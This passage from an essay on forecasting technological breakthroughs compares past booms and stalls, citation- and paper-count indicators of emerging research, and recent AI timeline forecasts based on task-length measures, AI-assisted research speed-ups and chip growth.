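| Protein structure, 2000–14 | Stalled | Stayed stalled until about 2014, then broke out | No signal: the number of teams was flat | Led by about three years: new contact methods | Led: contact scores rose from 2014 |
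| Nanotechnology, 2012 | Pausing before a second steep rise | Patents recovered, then grew more slowly than before | No signal: public money kept coming | Mixed: papers grew while patents dipped | No shared test |
| Cellulosic ethanol, 2007–11 | Booming | Fizzled | Misled: investors kept buying | Misled: both multiplied | Mixed: plant costs warned, KiOR's yields misled |
| Self-driving cars, 2022–23 | Failed | Spread quickly from 2023 | Misled: investors were leaving | — | Mixed: driverless miles led, takeover reports misled |
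| Language models, 2022–25 | Near their limit | Improved rapidly | Led: spending kept rising | Lagged: papers surged from 2023 | Led: mathematics scores jumped in 2024 |

Funding misled observers about both failures and successes. Expert systems and ethanol received heavy funding before they failed, and self-driving cars were losing funding just before they spread. Funding correctly indicated the outcome only for language models, where it also paid for much of the improvement.

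Counts of papers and patents did little better. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), fewer than 340 papers a year at five leading AI conferences had "language model" among their keywords until 2022. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, but OpenAI had already released GPT-3 in 2020. In protein research, a few papers did give early warning to anyone who read them, but the total number of papers would not have helped.

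Performance tests have the best record in the table, but they also include some of its worst entries. The bad ones either measured something other than the central problem, like the speed of Japan's logic machines, or let a company choose what to count. Independent judges helped in the protein and image contests, but they weren't essential. The Wrights measured their own glides and Waymo counts its own driverless miles, and both figures were useful because they recorded the job itself being done. All the table's labels benefit from hindsight.

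### Three possible explanations

Observers might have gone wrong because an obstacle outside the field was easing, because a small approach was improving while the field as a whole was not, or because they judged the field by a famous project.

Obstacles outside the field eased before several breakouts. Neural networks needed fast graphics chips and a large collection of labelled photographs, and protein structure prediction needed gene sequences and then techniques from image recognition. But outside obstacles also eased in fields that failed. Computers became much cheaper during the expert-systems boom, which mostly hurt the companies selling specialised machines. Oil at around $100 a barrel should have favoured cellulosic ethanol, but Range Fuels and KiOR still closed their plants. A breakout can also come long after an obstacle starts to ease, so easing is useful evidence mainly when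 the observer knows how much is enough. Gene databases grew for more than a decade before contact prediction improved, and someone who watched only engines would have expected flight years too early.

In more of the breakouts, a small approach was improving while the field as a whole stagnated. Gliders with good control improved while most inventors were giving up. Deep networks improved while hand-designed vision systems stood still, and contact prediction improved during the long stall in protein modelling. In late 2024, reinforcement learning was raising language models' mathematics scores just as larger pretraining runs disappointed their developers. Ethanol shows that this pattern is not a reliable sign of a breakout. Enzymes were getting cheaper while the industry struggled, but they handled only one step, and the rest of the plant still broke down. Deep networks, by contrast, could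 recognise an image from start to finish, so improving them directly improved the field's results.

Observers' focus on famous projects explains fewer of their mistakes. It matters most for flight, where the newspapers watched Langley, and for self-driving cars, where Argo's closure and Cruise's accident seemed to show that the field had stalled. GPT-5 had a similar effect on observers in 2025. But the organisers of the protein contest judged every entrant, so this explanation doesn't apply to them, and anyone who judged cellulosic ethanol by its best-known companies would have been right. Nobody has checked how often a small, improving approach also turns up in fields that stay stalled, which is what an observer would most need to know.

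### FUSE and the search for fast-growing research

Looking for small approaches by hand is slow, and governments have tried to automate it. In September 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), which aimed to detect emerging technologies from published papers and patents (IARPA, 2011). The programme ran until 2017, covered texts in English and Chinese, and sought forecasts two to five years ahead.

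The programme's managers struggled to define success. A topic that grows from two papers to six has tripled, but the increase may mean nothing. Later information also kept leaking into the data that researchers used to train their systems. After consulting likely users, the managers settled on a rough benchmark. At least 33% of the topics on a list should become prominent (precision), and the list should include at least 50% of all the topics that do (recall).

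Suppose 100 topics are going to take off and a system names 150. To meet the benchmark it must get 50 right, which leaves 100 false alarms and 50 misses. Weather forecasters combine these three numbers in the critical success index:

50 / (50 + 100 + 50) = 25%

The index excludes correct forecasts that nothing will happen, so nobody can raise it by always predicting "no". Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts would have scored 28 / (28 + 72 + 23), or about 23%, just below the benchmark.

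Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, applied the benchmark to nearly all of science. One of the three had been the programme's founding manager. They linked some 40 million documents from Scopus, a database of research literature, to the papers they cite. An algorithm divided the papers into about 100,000 clusters that mostly cite within themselves. Each cluster stands for a group of researchers working on one problem. New papers join the cluster they cite most.

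A cluster's growth was "exceptional" if its share of the world's papers rose by more than 8% a year. Klavans and colleagues looked three years ahead but measured growth from the cluster's earlier peak, which makes a large difference to a field recovering from a bust. A cluster that is at its peak today needs to reach

1.08³ ≈ 1.26

times its present share. Suppose another cluster peaked two years ago and has since lost 30% of its share. It must reach 1.08⁵, or 1.47, times its old peak, which is 2.1 times its present share.

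### What the indicator contains

The forecast combines four measurements, after converting each to a common scale:

- **Stage:** how recently the cluster reached its peak share.
- **Paper vitality:** how recent its papers from the past ten years are, on average.
- **Change in reference vitality:** whether its papers have begun to cite newer work than they used to.
- **Top journals:** how many of its papers appeared that year in the 250 leading journals.

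The weights are 0.292, 0.473, 0.100 and 0.113. For research on software-defined networks in 2014, the score was

0.292 × 3.47 + 0.473 × 5.03 + 0.100 × 0.54 + 0.113 × 3.12 ≈ 3.80

the highest in computing. The cluster's share then grew by 46% a year. Stage and paper vitality supply nearly nine-tenths of that score, so the indicator mostly amounts to a careful way of expecting recent growth to continue.

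The next table gives the results for 2014, for clusters with at least 20 papers that year. Later papers did not affect how the algorithm formed the clusters or where it placed new papers. But Klavans and colleagues fitted the weights to the growth that followed 2013 and 2014, and they set the number of picks at 1.5 times the number of clusters that grew exceptionally. A forecaster in 2014 could not have known that growth or that number, so the results may overstate the method's accuracy.

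| Field | Clusters that grew exceptionally | Precision | Recall | Met the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 5.7% | 45.9% | 68.3% | Yes |
| Computing | 5.3% | 42.9% | 64.5% | Yes |
| Biochemistry | 3.6% | 42.1% | 62.2% | Yes |
| Basic physics | 1.1% | 35.7% | 50.0% | Yes |
| Medicine | 2.1% | 35.4% | 51.3% | Yes |
| Engineering | 5.6% | 33.9% | 50.3% | Yes |
| Infectious disease | 2.2% | 31.0% | 42.9% | No |
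| Sustainability | 3.7% | 30.7% | 45.5% | No |
| Law, politics and economics | 3.5% | 19.7% | 29.7% | No |

Six of the nine fields met the benchmark, though the result for basic physics is based on only ten cases of exceptional growth. In computing, clusters the indicator picked were about eight times as likely to grow exceptionally as the average cluster, and eight of its ten top picks did so. But when Klavans and colleagues included the smallest clusters, the overall score was below the benchmark in every year.

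The method is of little use for spotting comebacks. Among the larger clusters, 18% of those at their peak in 2013 went on to grow exceptionally, compared with four of the 13,150 that had peaked more than five years earlier. Passing an old peak was more common. About 3.9% of all clusters that had peaked more than five years before 2011 did so in 2012, but many were so small that a few extra papers would have been enough.

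Klavans and colleagues also published ten forecasts in AI from 2018 data. The topics included generative adversarial networks (a way of making artificial images), image captioning and word embedding, which represents words as lists of numbers. None of the ten was labelled "language models". Klavans and colleagues planned to score the forecasts once they had data up to 2021, but Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, looked for the scores and did not find them.

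### Signs of revival in citation networks

A field's revival might show in citation patterns before it shows in the number of papers. *Structure in scientific networks* (Stewart, Rivas and Vuong, 2017) compared three areas of optics that use similar equipment. Research on plasmons, waves of electrons on a metal surface, was growing fast. Research on the photorefractive effect, in which light changes how a material bends light, was declining. Research on Brillouin scattering, in which light interacts with vibrations in a material, had slowed around 1990 and then revived.

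For each area, the researchers mapped the papers around each of the 100 most-cited papers published before 1999. Citation reach is the number of papers two steps away from a central paper divided by the number in its inner circle, which consists of the central paper, the papers it cites and the papers that cite it. If a paper cites three others, three later papers cite it, and those later papers also cite 14 other works in total, its reach is 14 / 7 = 2. A second measure, entropy, is higher when citations are spread over many papers.

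The growing and re-emerging areas both had higher reach than the waning one, and more entropy for a given number of citations, even though the re-emerging area, Brillouin scattering, was the smallest of the three. Researchers in a reviving field may therefore draw on a wider range of outside work. But the comparison covers only three areas, and the networks included citations up to 2015, long after Brillouin scattering had recovered. The waning area may also have partly changed its name, since papers on holography now seldom use the word "photorefractive".

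*Prediction of Emerging Technologies Based on Analysis of the U.S. Patent Citation* (2012) reports one success in one part of the patent system. Using citations up to 1991, Érdi, Makovi and colleagues found a cluster of patents that overlapped strongly with a class the US patent office created in 1997.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Davis, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research*, report a co-citation pattern that appears up to twelve years before a breakthrough. Two papers are co-cited when a later paper cites both. According to Gracia, the team tested the pattern on 21 discoveries associated with major prizes, not on a whole population of candidate topics. Such a sample can't show how often the pattern appears without a breakthrough following.

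Khanbayov and Kurban avoided that problem by scoring every topic with at least ten papers in 2022. Their warning sign has four parts: the topic is new, it recently grew at least 2.5-fold in a year, it appears at three or more of the five conferences, and it has between 5 and 300 papers a year. They set these thresholds using data up to 2021. They counted a topic as having "exploded" if its yearly number of papers reached three times the 2022 level by 2025.

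| | Exploded | Did not explode |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Sign absent in 2022 | 11 | 141 |

About 27% of the topics with the sign exploded, compared with 13.5% of all topics, and 63% of the topics that exploded had the sign. Its critical success index is 23%, almost the same as Finley's. The conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic could triple while its share of all papers rose by only about a third. The sign excludes older topics by design, so it misses revivals. Research on interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks work, more than quadrupled but was too old to qualify.

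Gracia proposes that each forecaster list twenty topics, fix the rule for judging them, record all the other candidates, and publish a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. In biomedical research, only 1.4% of topics triple their yearly papers within three years to at least 100. Gracia's detector made 120 picks, of which 85 met this standard, compared with about 27 for random picks from the same candidates. This is weak evidence, because Gracia developed the detector knowing the outcomes and his company has not published how it works. The first sealed lists are due to be judged in 2029.

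In a side analysis of funding, Gracia took the twenty topics that appeared in the most grants each year from each of eight large research funders. Between 21% and 36% of them grew that fast, compared with an expected 22% of topics picked at random. The matching relied on exact names and may have missed some grants, but the result agrees with the eight cases, in which funding was a poor predictor.

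Other recent systems forecast events that are easier to predict than breakthroughs. In *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026) predict which pairs of concepts will appear together in future papers. Given one pair that later does and one that doesn't, their model ranks the first higher about 95% of the time. They say explicitly that they forecast a possible precursor of breakthroughs, not the breakthroughs themselves.

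Language models can also propose what researchers will study next. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models summaries of recent work and asking for five ideas. With GPT-4.1, at least one idea matched a paper from roughly the next three months in 76% of trials. The small model Qwen2.5-7B reached 95%, but its ideas were broader, and a broad idea matches more papers. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of Qwen's advantage came from this breadth. Kahn and Wiener's vaguest forecasts for the year 2000 were also easier to count as correct because they were so broad.

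### More papers do not mean more ability

All these systems predict what researchers will write about. Gracia notes that a fashionable topic can pass his test without being true or useful. For example, papers on fuel from plant fibre multiplied while companies failed to make the fuel.

A field can also advance greatly while its share of papers barely changes. By Khanbayov and Kurban's count, reinforcement learning accounted for 5.6% of papers at the five conferences in 2017 and 6.1% in 2025. Over that period, it went from game-playing programs to large improvements in language models' mathematics.

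Paper counts may be more useful for spotting decline. In *What's next?*, Ofer, Kaufman and Linial (2023) predicted whether 125 topics, mostly in the life sciences, would gain or lose share of papers over five years. They were right 88% of the time, against 70% for a simple baseline. Declining topics tended to have unusually many review articles, which summarise earlier results, relative to original research. But a topic can also lose share because researchers have solved its main problem.

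### Sleeping beauties

Some important papers, which researchers call sleeping beauties, attract almost no citations for years and then a great many. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on a statistical method drew few citations for more than a century, and the 1935 paper on quantum theory by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen also became widely cited only after a long delay. Paul Werbos's 1974 thesis on back-propagation followed a similar pattern over a shorter period.

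Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured this in 22 million papers. Their score draws a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, then adds up how far the paper fell below that line:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the year with the most citations. If a paper has no citations until the tenth year after publication, when it gets 50, the line rises by five a year and the score is 5 + 10 + … + 45 = 225. A paper whose citations rise by the same number every year scores zero.

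In the ninth year, the paper's score is zero. It has never been cited, so its best year so far is its first, and the line from its first year to its best year has no length. Papers that nobody will ever cite also score zero. The score depends on the later peak, so it can identify a sleeping beauty only after the paper's citations have risen.

Ke and colleagues found no sharp boundary between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, which go largely unnoticed for years before being heavily cited. Many of the extreme cases were recognized more than fifty years after publication. The top ones often became important in a different discipline, where specialists in the original field might not have looked. Standard models of citation can't predict such late recognition because in them a paper that starts slowly stays obscure. Chance may account for some milder cases. In *A mathematical theory of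 citing*, a simulation in which scientists pick references largely at random still produces a paper that is recognized only after ten years.

Long neglect is a poor reason to expect a revival. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, cites earlier findings that the chance of a rarely cited paper being rediscovered drops quickly the longer it is neglected. Laplace's rule likewise lowers the estimated chance of success after each failure. Patents might offer a clue, since van Raan (2016), in *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, found that patents cite sleeping beauties, papers rediscovered after long neglect, significantly more often than normal papers. But he started from papers that had already been rediscovered, so this does not show that a patent citation can identify a neglected paper that will be rediscovered later.

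### How much one sign should change a forecast

An imperfect sign can still be worth a lot if it appears much more often before recoveries than before failures. Suppose a field has just gone through a bust, and the observer starts with a 40% chance of recovery, The Economist's estimate for technologies in the trough. Suppose also that some sign, such as a small approach winning outside tests, appears in 70% of fields that recover and 20% of those that don't. Both percentages are invented. Out of 100 such fields:

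| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field recovers | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Field never recovers | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The sign appears in 40 fields, and 28 of them recover, so seeing it raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 70%. Only 12 of the 60 fields without it recover, so its absence lowers the chance to 20%.

The same calculation works with odds, the chance of recovery divided by the chance of failure. The starting odds are 40/60. The sign appears in 70% of recoveries and 20% of failures, so it multiplies the odds by 70/20, or 3.5, to give 7 to 3. The sign's effect on the forecast depends only on this ratio. If the sign also appeared in 70% of failures, the ratio would be 1 and the forecast would stay at 40%. Cheaper computing is a weak sign because it preceded both the failure of expert systems and the success of neural networks.

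In Khanbayov and Kurban's table, their sign was present for 63% of the topics that exploded and 27% of those that did not, so its presence multiplies the odds of an explosion by about 2.3. That would raise a starting chance of 40% to about 61%. This ratio can't be used for a field after a bust, because the sign excludes older topics.

Observers can most easily go wrong when they combine signs. A second sign as strong as the invented one would raise the chance of recovery from 70% to 89%, but only if the two are independent both among fields that recover and among those that don't. If the second sign merely repeats the first, the chance stays at 70%. Papers and patents often rise together because the same laboratories produce both, so an observer who counts them as separate signs makes the same mistake as the medical program MYCIN, which could count one symptom twice.

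## Which signals could improve judgments about AI timelines

Since the 1950s, people have published predicted dates for human-level AI, but until recently they got little feedback from events. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 such predictions from a database compiled at the Singularity Institute. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar spread. The paper also tested the popular theory that experts expect AI to arrive just before they die, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

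These figures suggest that expertise made little difference to the dates people chose. They do not show that the dates were wrong, because most were still in the future. A forecast of the usual 16 to 25 years, made in 2012, gives a date between 2028 and 2037, which some well-informed forecasters now consider too late.

Armstrong and Sotala expected poor forecasts because experts judge best when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts. They also thought that people can forecast steady work fairly well but not new ideas, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs new ideas. Alpöge proved it with Claude 14 years later, and the Lean community certified the proof in November 2026.

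In a separate review of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978. By 1970 he expected such a machine around 1994, so his forecast had moved from 16 years away to 24. In the earliest known survey, from 1972, 27% of 67 computer scientists expected human-level AI within 20 years and another 32% in 20 to 50 years. Both periods have passed, so about 59% were too optimistic.

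After 1973, few experts gave dates for human-level AI. Muehlhauser reports only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992, and thinks the 1980s boom was mainly about selling expert systems. The boom's failure is therefore weak evidence that forecasts of human-level AI are usually too early. The surviving forecasts are also a narrow sample, since 46 of the 65 in one collection came from the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists and a single series of interviews.

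Muehlhauser considers the 1965 critique by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early AI sceptic, largely correct. But Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Readers who missed the difference could have mistaken a sound criticism of one approach for a limit on all approaches.

### Forecasts that have come due since 2021

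In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to forecast AI scores on two tests, MATH and MMLU. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the scores were in "the far right tail" of what the forecasters had considered possible. By the second year machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, still underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar error. AI experts surveyed in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, thought it would take years before AI could write a high-school history essay.

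In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared more recent forecasts with what happened. Some of the forecasts are his own, from a panel he joined in August 2025.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open mathematical problem (over 1,000 AI researchers, 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
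| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

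Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests, so the typical forecaster's error was even larger. He blames his own error on putting his forecasts about halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, and on expecting scores to rise by a steady number of points. If a score has just gone from 10% to 20%, adding another 10 points gives 30%, while doubling again gives 40%.

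Forecasts erred in both directions. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and the quantities in *AI 2027* moved more slowly overall than the scenario predicted, despite the revenue figure. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Test scores may exaggerate overall progress, because people build tests from tasks that current models fail, and developers then work on those tasks. A forecaster who was too pessimistic about tests may therefore not have been too pessimistic about the economy.

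### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group. The group's dates barely changed in August and became much earlier in November.

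The main cause of the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now estimate a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

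Several simple extrapolations put the arrival of an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of them use recent data from Anthropic. If that company's recent pace was a temporary jump, those extrapolations will all be wrong.

The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's findings and should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies were describing rapid progress.

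Some forecasters have serious arguments for later dates. FutureSearch (2025) helped write the forecast behind *AI 2027* but expected superhuman coding AI to take about three times as long as its co-authors did. It found support in AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's answer when asked what the bottlenecks were: "Actually making it work." Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute and research staff to cause further delay, before counting any help from AI.

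People can read the same figures and still disagree because they have different ideas of how technology develops. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that these ideas matter more to the debate than technical facts do. Optimists tend to expect exponential trends to continue through a succession of new methods, and sceptics do not. Such trends can mislead. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

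### Length of tasks

According to Understanding AI, METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last increase was fourfold in six months, or a doubling every three months.

METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

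p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's 50% length and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, (t/h)^β is ¼. If β is 1, a model with a 50% length of 12 hours has an 80% length of three hours. If β is 0.7, the 80% length is only about 1 hour 40 minutes. An employer who wants reliable work should therefore look at the 80% figure, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* also recommends for deciding how much work needs no review.

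The measure is easy to misread. It gives the amount of human labour a model can replace, not how long the model can work alone, as METR (2026) explained in a January note on the measure's limits. It is also imprecise. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a crucial part of the original curve depended on only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% length at 59 minutes. This was because the model failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down.

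The tasks are also mostly software work, an area where companies try especially hard to improve AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) add that nobody knows what task length would show that AI can replace programmers, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up a company's own engineers, and they also use revenue.

*METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months but considered a return to the older seven-month pace by the end of 2026. Starting from a time horizon of 12 hours in February, the slower pace would lead to about 32 hours in December and the faster one to about 87. To tell the two paces apart, METR would need tasks that take a person about two working weeks.

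### Research done by AI

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

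These figures show rapid change inside two leading companies, but they don't measure progress directly. OpenAI counts only tasks that people chose to hand to an agent, and people may get better at choosing suitable tasks as they gain experience. Anthropic used ratings from its own models. A company can also automate most of its tasks and still be held up by the ones it hasn't automated.

Measuring the speed-up directly has proved difficult. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey because of the survey's small sample and framing, and because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Trials that randomly assign programmers to work with or without AI also have problems. METR (2026) found in February that developers were declining to take part or withholding tasks, and a trial will understate AI's usefulness if the people and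 tasks that benefit most are missing.

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic is the best outside evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up the teams that build it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing use, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But its estimate of a twofold speed-up ranged from 1.1 times to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers.

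Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Suppose better software and more training compute used to contribute equally to progress, one unit a year each. To get four units a year without faster growth in compute, software has to contribute three. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in software rises with the square root of labour, so three times the progress requires

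3² = 9

times the labour. Cotra's rough estimate is ten, because the easiest ideas run out, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. This also explains why counts of code are a poor guide to progress. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic’s code in September* (2026) reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

### Chips and borrowing

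Computing power is the main input to AI progress that outsiders can track. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the new rate, a tenfold increase takes about 30 months, up from about 15. This would be strong evidence of a slowdown if progress depended on chips alone.

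But the total is still growing quickly, and companies can use each chip more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit that work. Chip sales alone would not show that growth, while agent capacity alone might hide a shortage of computing power for large training runs. So far, AI progress has not slowed along with the growth in chips. Epoch AI found that improvement on several measures of ability sped up from 2024, when reasoning models appeared, although this may not be true of tasks whose answers are hard to check.

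AI borrowing could affect chips later. In November 2026 the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to the Reuters article *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank worries that trouble in one part of the market could spread to the rest.

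A bust in AI investment would lead to stagnation only if lenders withdrew, companies bought fewer chips, and better software did not make up the difference. Each step could take months, and developers would still have the chips they had already bought. Self-driving cars were losing investors just before they spread, so a fall in AI share prices would be weak evidence about AI's abilities.

### Code written and software released

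AI has increased the amount of code programmers write much more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

A bottleneck could produce this gap. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work of making a release, while planning, testing and review take the other 64%. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the output of releases rises by a factor of

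1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.30

Even if coding took no time, the factor would be only 1.56. The same calculation could apply to AI research if people still have to choose the experiments and check the results.

The gap could exist even if AI is useful, because programmers may be improving existing products or writing software for their own use that never appears in a public count. One company ordered its 802 developers to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise (He and colleagues, 2026, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*). Releases will be most informative as a trend. If they start to catch up with coding, the bottleneck in review and testing is probably easing.

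### What makes AI unusual

Protein researchers tracked progress with the same contest for 26 years before models' predictions matched experimental results about as closely as anyone could measure. AI tests stop being useful much sooner. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 94% in September 2026. Researchers then need a new test, which takes time to build. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A month later, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could already complete tasks that take people 12 hours.

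Leading results may also stay private. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below 2 and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Outsiders who relied on the public wording would have thought the company was further from doubling its research speed than it was.

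The largest difference from the earlier cases is that AI can speed up its own development. The Wrights' aeroplane did not help them design the next one. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but an estimate of the future pace is extremely sensitive to small differences. Suppose the work left before some milestone would take three years at the historical pace:

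| Pace of progress | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times the historical pace, constant | 26 months |
| Twice the historical pace, constant | 18 months |
| Twice at first, doubling every year | 12 months |
| Twice at first, doubling every six months | 10 months |

All four rows are compatible with METR's range for the present speed, so its estimate alone is not enough to determine when the milestone will arrive. The table also assumes that the amount of remaining work is known. If six years' worth remains, the rows with a constant pace take twice as long, but the fastest row takes only about four months longer.

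### A procedure, applied to one claim

One current argument is that AI progress will slow because computing power is growing more slowly. Lifland and Kokotajlo made a version of it in February, leaving aside any help from AI. An observer can turn the argument into a forecast in six steps.

1. **Name the kind of stagnation.** The argument concerns results. A fall in share prices or slow adoption by businesses would not count in its favour.

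2. **Fix a test and a date.** The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, so it can outlast any one of them. Progress will count as slower if the best public model gains fewer points on the index during 2027 than during 2026. The forecast is void if governments or companies impose a general pause, since a deliberate slowdown would not show that the technology had met a limit.

3. **Track inputs apart from results.** Slower growth in chip sales is the reason for the forecast, so it cannot also serve as proof that the forecast was right. The observer records chip sales, borrowing and research staff in one list and scores on the index in another.

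4. **Look for an easing bottleneck.** Research labour is getting cheaper as AI does more of it, which could offset slower growth in chips. The observer should watch the tasks that agents do worst. If OpenAI's 25% success rate on code that serves models stays low while other rates rise, people will still hold up the whole process.

5. **Give a probability.** Knowing nothing else, an observer might start at 50%, since either year could be the faster one. Suppose slower chip growth is 1.5 times as likely to appear before a slowdown as before continued acceleration, and METR's findings are a third as likely. The odds become 1 × 1.5 × ⅓ = 0.5, which is a probability of about 33%. Both ratios are judgments, and someone who thinks 2026 was an unusually good year should start above 50%. The Bank of England's warning gets no separate ratio, because much of the borrowing pays for the same chips.

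6. **Score it later.** If progress does slow, the squared error is 0.44, and if it does not, the error is 0.11. A forecaster who said 50% will score 0.25 either way.

A score on one question mostly reflects luck, so the observer needs to answer many such questions with short deadlines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends contests on milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can build a track record on the arrival of AGI. It cites a forecasting tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which systematic scoring identified people and methods that did much better than simple baselines.
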